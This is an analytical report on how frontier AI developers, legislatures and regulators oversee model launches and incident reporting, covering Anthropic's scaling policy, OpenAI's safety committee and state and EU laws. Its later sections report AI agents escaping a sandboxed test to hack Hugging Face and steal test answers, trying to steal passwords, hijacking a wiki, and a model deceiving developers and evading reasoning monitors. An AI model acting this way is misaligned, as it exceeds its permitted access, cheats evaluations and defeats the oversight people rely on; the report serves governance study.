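The prospectus describes launch decisions in general terms. A team at Anthropic tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. According to Sharma, a safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the safety and security of models. Sharma doesn't describe the committee as having a veto like the SSC's. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave launch decisions to the board.

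Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires a risk report every three to six months, which must explain how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
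2. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT.

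The directors and trustees therefore usually receive the report after managers have made the decision. They also receive the internal comments, which is useful because these could reveal a disagreement that is understated in the final report. But a board that objects to the decision has to reverse it, which is harder than withholding approval.

There is one exception, the only case in which the policy gives the trust a vote on whether Anthropic may go ahead. Suppose Anthropic's experts conclude that its models create a serious risk, but managers want to continue because competitors' models are just as dangerous. The managers could argue that stopping would barely reduce the danger to the world. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and competing companies will often be tempted to use it. If it plays a major role in a decision to continue, both the board and the trust must explicitly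 approve the risk report.

The main difficulty is deciding when the exception applies. Managers might believe that a model is safe enough in absolute terms and mention competitors only as a supporting point. The policy doesn't define a "major role", and it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The officer is also one of the two people whose decision would stand if the exception didn't apply. The directors and trustees see the report afterwards and could object that they should have had a vote, but the model might already be in use by then.

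There is another gap because Anthropic doesn't write a full risk report for each launch. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate, shorter analysis of that model's risks. The approval rule refers only to risk reports, so it is unclear whether the board and trust would have to approve an argument about competitors that first appeared in one of these analyses.

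### The trust's other rights and staff complaints

In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the LTBT the right to regular briefings from the company and the power to demand an outside review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic also now needs the trustees' approval for its choice of reviewers. An outside review is otherwise compulsory only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can decide by itself that a public version leaves out too much.

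These rights may prove more useful than the power to elect directors. If a trustee suspects that something is wrong, the trust can ask a specialist to look at the evidence, so the trustee doesn't have to either accept management's account or remove a director. A specialist would also help trustees who lack technical knowledge. The trustees also have a public outlet, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes a closing commentary from the trust.

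Employees can report a suspected violation of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. Managers must investigate each report and update the board every quarter on all of them, including those they dismiss. If they confirm a violation that involves a material safety risk, they must tell the board promptly. If a complaint is about the officer personally, its recipients must include at least one director. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive.

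At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the complete risk report, so many people could notice if managers misdescribed a model. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the company's decisions were right.

All these rules are voluntary, and Anthropic can change them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust has no veto over changes to its own rights under the policy, though it can replace directors who vote for changes it dislikes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It must publish each new version by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to warn anyone beforehand.

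Anthropic's revisions have reduced what its policy requires while strengthening oversight of it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, dated from the first version. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause. Version 3.2, released two months after the February rewrite, gave the trust its new rights.

### A disputed launch

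The differences between the two companies would be clearest if each chief executive wanted to release a model that the safety staff considered dangerous.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could advise against a launch, and the chief executive could overrule it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could then require a halt. If managers ignored the order, the foundation could claim that the company had broken its contract. Schuett and colleagues warn that breaking a contract with an outside board often leads only to compensation, but the foundation's board has a stronger power because it can replace the company's directors. However, some foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they might have to vote on removing themselves.

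At Anthropic, the chief executive would have to decide with the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it gives the officer no special protection against dismissal. If both supported the launch, staff could complain, and the board could overrule managers under its general authority over the company. The four directors the trust elects would form a majority if the trust had filled all four seats and the four agreed. They wouldn't have to follow the trustees' wishes, and unlike OpenAI's directors, they would have to weigh shareholders' financial interests even on safety questions.

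The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that is a slow way to stop a launch that is days away. On paper, OpenAI's SSC therefore has more direct power over a release, so it should do better on the ability to act in the formula from the worked example above. Anthropic's LTBT may do better on the willingness to act because its trustees are more independent of the business. Neither company's documents guarantee that the committee or the trustees will hear about a problem before managers decide what to do.

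Financial pressure could decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic delays a launch. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and promises to customers. A board that learns only during a dispute that a delay would cause a financial crisis will find it hard to insist on one. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release. Neither OpenAI's memorandum nor Anthropic's policy requires a plan for the cost of a delay.

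### Executive committees at other developers

Other large developers rely mostly on their own managers. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review and approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. They included the AGI Safety Council, for extreme risks from very capable systems, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, for the company's work more generally. The framework required an appropriate governance body to accept the safety case for a dangerous model before general release. This gave the body a substantive power of approval, but senior managers lead the councils, and the framework let the company choose which body decided.

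Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. A committee with members from two companies might be harder for either company to control, although both made money from the same launches. For frontier models generally, Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework gave the final decision to executive officers or people they chose. It also subjected the process to internal audit and oversight by the board of directors, the checks Schuett recommends.

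Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework gave a leadership team the power to approve a release, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework relied on individual "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as cyberattacks, and described no separate review board. Individual responsibility makes it clear whom to blame, but it doesn't require anyone outside the management chain to agree to a launch.

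| Body | Members | Written power over a launch | Who can change that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Foundation directors | Can require safeguards or a halt | Foundation's board, after notifying California |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Managers | Advises the chief executive | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic's LTBT | Outside trustees | Must approve some risk reports; elects most directors | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
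| Anthropic's board | Directors | Must approve some risk reports; can overrule managers | The board for the policy; shareholders and trustees for the charter |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Managers | Make the decision in most cases | Anthropic's board |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | Managers | Approve safety cases for dangerous models | Google's leadership |
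| Microsoft's executive officers (2025) | Managers | Make the decision | Microsoft's leadership and board |
| Meta's leadership team (2025) | Managers | Makes the decision | Meta's leadership |
| xAI's risk owners (2025) | Staff | Manage the risks in their own area | xAI's leadership |

### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process, including oversight such as whether a committee of the board of directors supervises risk.

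The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so developers could improve considerably by adopting each other's practices. Most of the frameworks also did not specify how much risk the company would tolerate or when it would pause development. Those gaps weaken oversight, because a committee has more trouble objecting to a launch when no rule defines unacceptable risk.

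The comparison predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and the publication of its trust agreement, so its scores don't describe the rules in force in December 2026. It also measures written rules rather than practice. A company can earn credit for a committee that rarely meets, or lose points because it never describes its careful review process. For example, the resignation that left a seat empty on Anthropic's board would not have changed any score based on the trust's legal rights.

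## What lawmakers and officials are entitled to learn

Most of the rules described so far are ones that developers wrote for themselves and can rewrite. Legislation now also requires them to give governments some safety information. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026, and New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. The United States still had no federal statute of this kind in December 2026. Under the Californian, New York and European rules, the company provides the information, in practice through its managers. None of these rules gives a safety review board its own reporting line to officials or lawmakers.

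### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, as Brookings explains, but the company decides how to design it. A committee of managers or a single executive would satisfy the law. Once the framework is public, the company must follow it or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework says a committee will approve each launch, the company breaks the law by skipping that approval, unless it has first amended the framework and published its reasons.

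Large developers must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, about risks from models they use internally. They normally send a confidential summary of their assessments every three months. This matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it. But the summaries cover only the assessments the company chose to carry out. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal research institute LawAI with its recommendations on SB 53, points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing these risks less thoroughly.

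Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, the report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. A broader category covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

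The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but they don't have to. LawAI adds that the law doesn't authorise them to share the internal-use summaries. Lawmakers are sure to receive only an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents, and the first isn't due until 2027.

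One part of SB 53 does require companies to inform their boards. A company must give employees responsible for managing critical risks an anonymous internal way to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It must send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a complaint with an officer or director accused in it. Anthropic's own policy has no such exception for complaints about the chief executive.

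Directors therefore receive some information that managers can't lawfully withhold, which partly addresses the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model. But three months is a long time when a company may launch a model within weeks, and the rule may not cover engineers whose jobs don't involve critical risks. Employees can also go to the attorney general, who isn't bound by the company's timetable.

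### The board California rejected

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, including specialists in AI safety and in weapons of mass destruction, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The board would have approved state regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should check developers, but unlike OpenAI's SSC, it wouldn't have reviewed individual launches.

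Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. On the same day, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced that he had signed a law expanding the Office of Emergency Services' work on AI threats to critical infrastructure. He also convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify". SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law and was much narrower than SB 1047, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted. SB 53 did not include the earlier bill's board.

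### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

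New York kept a stricter deadline, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write its own rules and so could ask for more detail. However, New York defines an incident as California does, so officials will hear about the same few events, only sooner.

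Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which its emergency management agency administers, according to KPMG. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws by AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed.

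The safety chapter of this code, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a safety review board. It divides the work into four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board of directors or to another suitable independent body, such as a council.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to the executives who run the business.
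- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one executive who isn't also in charge of the research or products that create the risks.
- **Assurance** comes from internal or outside auditors, who tell the overseers whether the process works.

This arrangement is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends. A company can choose another arrangement if it shows that the alternative works as well. The code doesn't give the overseers a veto over launches.

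A company that follows the code must send the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the European market, a detailed report on that model's risks. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and most other serious harm within fifteen. The company's internal overseers don't report to the AI Office themselves, and if they disagree with management's account, the code doesn't require the company to pass on their view.

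### Federal commitments and bills

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review each company's progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

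Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed on dates. Each is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. This is the first federal measure to give such committees a specific task, but none of the dated commitments involves sending the committee's conclusions to the government or Congress. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

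Congress has considered several stronger measures. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed suspending state AI laws for three years as part of a national framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They followed in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits and incident reports. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

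By early December the leading proposals no longer overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does.

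Of the three bills, the SAFE draft would most change who learns what. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. These evaluators could see bad results directly, whereas the other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. However, most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and none of the three bills had become law.

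### Following a failed safeguard test

Suppose a tester at a large developer finds that a model's safeguards don't stop it from helping with biological weapons. The company already uses the model internally but hasn't launched it, and nobody has been harmed.

California would not count this failure as a critical safety incident. If the company had assessed the risk, the Office of Emergency Services might read about it up to three months later in a summary of internal risks. New York's rules would have much the same effect. If the company repaired the safeguard before launch, its public report could describe the new version without mentioning the failure. In Europe, the failure should appear in the risk report that the AI Office receives at launch, because the code expects companies to report how a model performs when testers push it to its limits. If the company never launched the model there,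 the AI Office might not learn of the failure.

Directors have no guarantee of hearing promptly either. In California, they would learn of the test within a quarter if an employee reported it through the anonymous channel. Otherwise, whether and when they heard would depend on the company's own procedures.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Failed test, no harm | Failure that leads to a cyberattack |
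|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Possibly in a quarterly summary | Report within 15 days, if it meets the narrow definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Possibly in a similar summary | Report within 72 hours, under the same definition |
| EU AI Act and code | In force | In the risk report due at launch | Report within 5 days, if it counts as a serious breach |
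| White House commitment | Voluntary | No duty to report | No duty to report |

A case in July 2026 tested the last column. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a system without internet access. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models had caused it.

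*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to complete the task. It was even harder to show that the episode had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that companies would often need an investigation to answer such questions, even though a report is meant to start one.

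OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the law clearly obliged it to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding. Another reason for doubt is that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way, and LawAI thinks its involvement gives the EU a better claim to a report. OpenAI didn't report a separate incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public library of software packages and some tried to steal passwords.

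A duty to report also fails if the company doesn't notice the problem. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

A California executive order calls for a wider definition of incidents, and LawAI recommends that it cover any escape from a developer's controls or any autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill.

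### Should lawmakers hear directly?

Arnold and Llerena argue that officials should share incident reports with governors and legislatures. Most of the effort goes into producing a report, and it is wasted if the report stays with a state agency that has little authority. Lawmakers who see the evidence can also write better laws and may find it easier to agree on them. According to LawAI, Arnold has since said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and that officials need to be able to investigate serious incidents. LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to demand records and testimony, bring in outside experts and publish what it finds. This would give lawmakers information that didn't depend on the company's own account.

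One objection is that information may leak. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed public reports could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. This concern applies more to publication than to confidential briefings, and California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Still, the risk of a leak grows with every legislator and aide who receives a copy.

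Lawmakers may also not understand what they receive. Trump defended self-regulation partly by arguing that AI models are "very complex" and hard for outsiders to examine. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a congressional task force on AI. Arnold and Llerena, who favour sharing, concede that states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security, and they expect governments to rely partly on outside auditors. Lawmakers' lack of understanding is a weaker objection to a safety review board that reports to them than to sending them the raw results, because the board's members could explain what a failed test means.

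Politicisation is harder to solve. In early 2026 the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although an appeals court upheld the exclusion under a different law. In its commentary on the appeal, LawAI warns that officials could threaten such exclusions to pressure companies on other matters. A developer that fears such treatment has a reason to tell the government as little as the law allows. Confidentiality wouldn't reassure it, because the officials who read its reports might be the ones it fears. Reporting to a legislature as well as an agency would give some protection, because opposition members would see the same findings.

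## How safety bodies at AI developers have acted in practice

Public evidence of how these bodies behave begins in late 2022, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Much of it came from former employees, reporters and a lawsuit, because the companies seldom describe their committees' work. In two early episodes, a body with clear formal powers did not get the outcome it wanted. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since delayed several launches, but outsiders don't know which ones or why.

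### An unapproved test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it found out.

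OpenAI's own directors also learned of the test late. Keach Hagey recounts in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that an employee mentioned it to a director in a corridor. The director had just left a six-hour board meeting at which managers hadn't brought it up. Hagey also describes a meeting that winter at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of the features.

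There is good evidence that the Indian test went ahead without the board's approval, but the reason is not well documented. Someone at Microsoft may have ignored the board deliberately, or may have assumed that a small test didn't count as a release. Either way, Microsoft had the model and its staff could switch it on without asking for approval, so nobody had to overrule the board. A veto is much stronger if it is technically impossible for engineers to launch a model without the board's approval.

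### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. The only reason they gave was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. The nonprofit controlled the whole business at the time, so the directors had the formal authority to dismiss him.

The decision lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, signed their letter although he had voted for the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who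 had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed and later joined the SSC.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who overrules her agent gets the outcome she chose. OpenAI's directors overruled their chief executive but could not enforce the decision, because the staff could leave together and had somewhere else to work. To have real authority, the directors needed the staff to accept the decision, or at least to stay, even if they had had better information.

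It is less clear that this was a defeat for safety oversight. The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and the company published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct hadn't required his removal. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

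These accounts are compatible, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge a launch properly, even if no particular launch provoked the dismissal. The directors also chose the most drastic action available to them and gave the staff almost no reasons. Employees would have had less cause to resign over a short delay to a single model, especially if the board had explained the danger. That is a guess, but the SSC's later experience gives it some support.

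### The committee without Altman

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman among its members, so the chief executive helped oversee launches he was responsible for. He left the committee that September, after its 90-day review. Peters reported in The Verge that Zico Kolter was the chair and that D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman were the other members. Kolter was the only AI researcher in the group. Nakasone is a retired general who led the US National Security Agency, and Seligman is a lawyer and former senior Sony executive.

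Altman's departure removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though the remaining members continued to serve alongside him on the full board. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the members dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. The article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to badly designed chatbots that harm people's mental health.

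Until Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, the public didn't know whether the committee had ever delayed a model. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Kolter told the court there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. The testimony became more widely known through Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring and now monitors whether the company keeps its promises.

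OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit still had some control, but Kolter spoke under oath and gave a specific number, so the two requests probably happened as he described. Even the coalition relies on his testimony in rating OpenAI as compliant with the clause that lets the SSC require a halt.

The published agreement leaves open whether the SSC reviews every launch. His wording suggests that at least major launches wait for the committee, because the "final review" can't begin until the committee has its data, but this is only an inference from a phrase in oral testimony.

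The quoted testimony doesn't establish how much the delays mattered, because Kolter didn't identify the models, the length of the delays or the problems that caused them. A three-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as a delay. The lack of pushback is ambiguous for the same reason. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. The dismissal in 2023 provoked a revolt because it threatened the company's leadership and its employees' wealth, and as far as outsiders know, the SSC has never asked for anything comparable.

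### The committee and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one. The SSC's written remit also covers development, but if the committee works mainly through final reviews before launches, it would not have reviewed this model.

The SSC's role after the incident is documented only in outline. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was investigating the incident with the committee's oversight. It had introduced strict controls that slowed its research and was regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their effects. A week later, it promised to go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

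Nothing comparable is known about the weeks before the incident, when the committee could have heard warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board or didn't see its significance. They closed some of the security holes, and the tests resumed. Not For Private Gain adds that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test in question but advised that stopping it "was not required".

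If the people managing the problem hadn't understood it, the part-time directors on the SSC probably hadn't either, though no one has confirmed this. The coalition has asked OpenAI to disclose when it told the committee about each incident and what the committee did in response. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, reports that California's attorney general is also investigating. He may be able to obtain an answer that the public can't.

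OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but didn't run it on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A director who asked in June which internal tests were unmonitored could have exposed the gap without any technical knowledge of the attack, and that might have helped more than a veto.

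The SSC, a committee of part-time directors, couldn't have followed the attack quickly enough to intervene. The agents found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, ran their own code on its servers the next day, and had spread across several groups of servers by 12 July. Such a committee can only make sure beforehand that somebody on duty has the information and authority to stop a test.

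OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI didn't mention the SSC when it announced these rules, so it is unclear whether the committee demanded them, approved them or was only told about them.

### Who decided on the Astra models

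After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of the work on Astra, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The company presented these as its own decisions and didn't mention the SSC in either announcement. Given Kolter's testimony, the committee probably reviewed the model, since it would be odd for it to skip a release at the Critical level. But there is no public evidence of what it asked or whether anyone objected.

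OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it was also harder to monitor, because it was less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a lower rate of misbehaviour against a lower chance of noticing it. An independent committee would be useful for a judgement like this, because the staff who built the model and the managers who want to sell it both have reasons to emphasise the lower rate of misbehaviour.

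Written standards gave the SSC little help. OpenAI's framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which the company was supposed to make before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having made the update, and argues that the company was improvising the safeguards. A committee in that position has to decide what is safe enough while also deciding whether the model qualifies, with a launch date approaching.

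On 28 September, according to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security warnings. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use. Still, a committee that relied on OpenAI's own tests three weeks earlier would have been more reassured about the model.

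The same day, OpenAI confirmed it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the "trade-off" between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when the work gets difficult. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government seems to have required it. It is unclear who at OpenAI made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against the launch, the SSC may have insisted on a halt, or managers may have dropped the model before either body had to act.

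Jackson doubts that OpenAI was seeking publicity by making its technology seem dangerously powerful, partly because investors were already reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The decision also risked losing customers. A choice that carries such risks is better evidence of sincere concern than a statement of principle.

OpenAI planned to keep building on the same underlying model while it worked on the failings, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. This is roughly how a refusal should work, with the developer fixing the problem before trying again. It is not publicly known whether the SSC set any conditions for the new attempt.

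| Decision | Date | Who made it, as far as is known | Known role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying two unnamed models | Before mid-May 2026 | SSC and OpenAI's managers | Formally requested the delays |
| Restricting research after the Hugging Face incident | July 2026 | OpenAI | Received regular briefings and oversaw the investigation |
| Slowing Astra's development | August 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |
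| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained it | Unknown |
| Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra | By November 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |

### A critical assessment and a new member

In early September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the Not For Private Gain coalition assessed OpenAI's first ten months under its agreement with the attorneys general. It welcomed Kolter's testimony but doubted that the SSC had the means to do its job. All the committee's members were part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. The foundation had hired people for its grants and general operations, but only since March, and it still had no chief executive.

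Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had said something similar in court when a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition accepts that the foundation needn't do its own safety research, but objects that Taylor's description leaves out the foundation's duty to check the company's work.

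Its other main criticism was of the overlap between the two boards. Kolter was the only one of the foundation's ten directors not on the company's board. The coalition counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It included D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, because Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot service Poe. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he personally owned shares in Cerebras, which had signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

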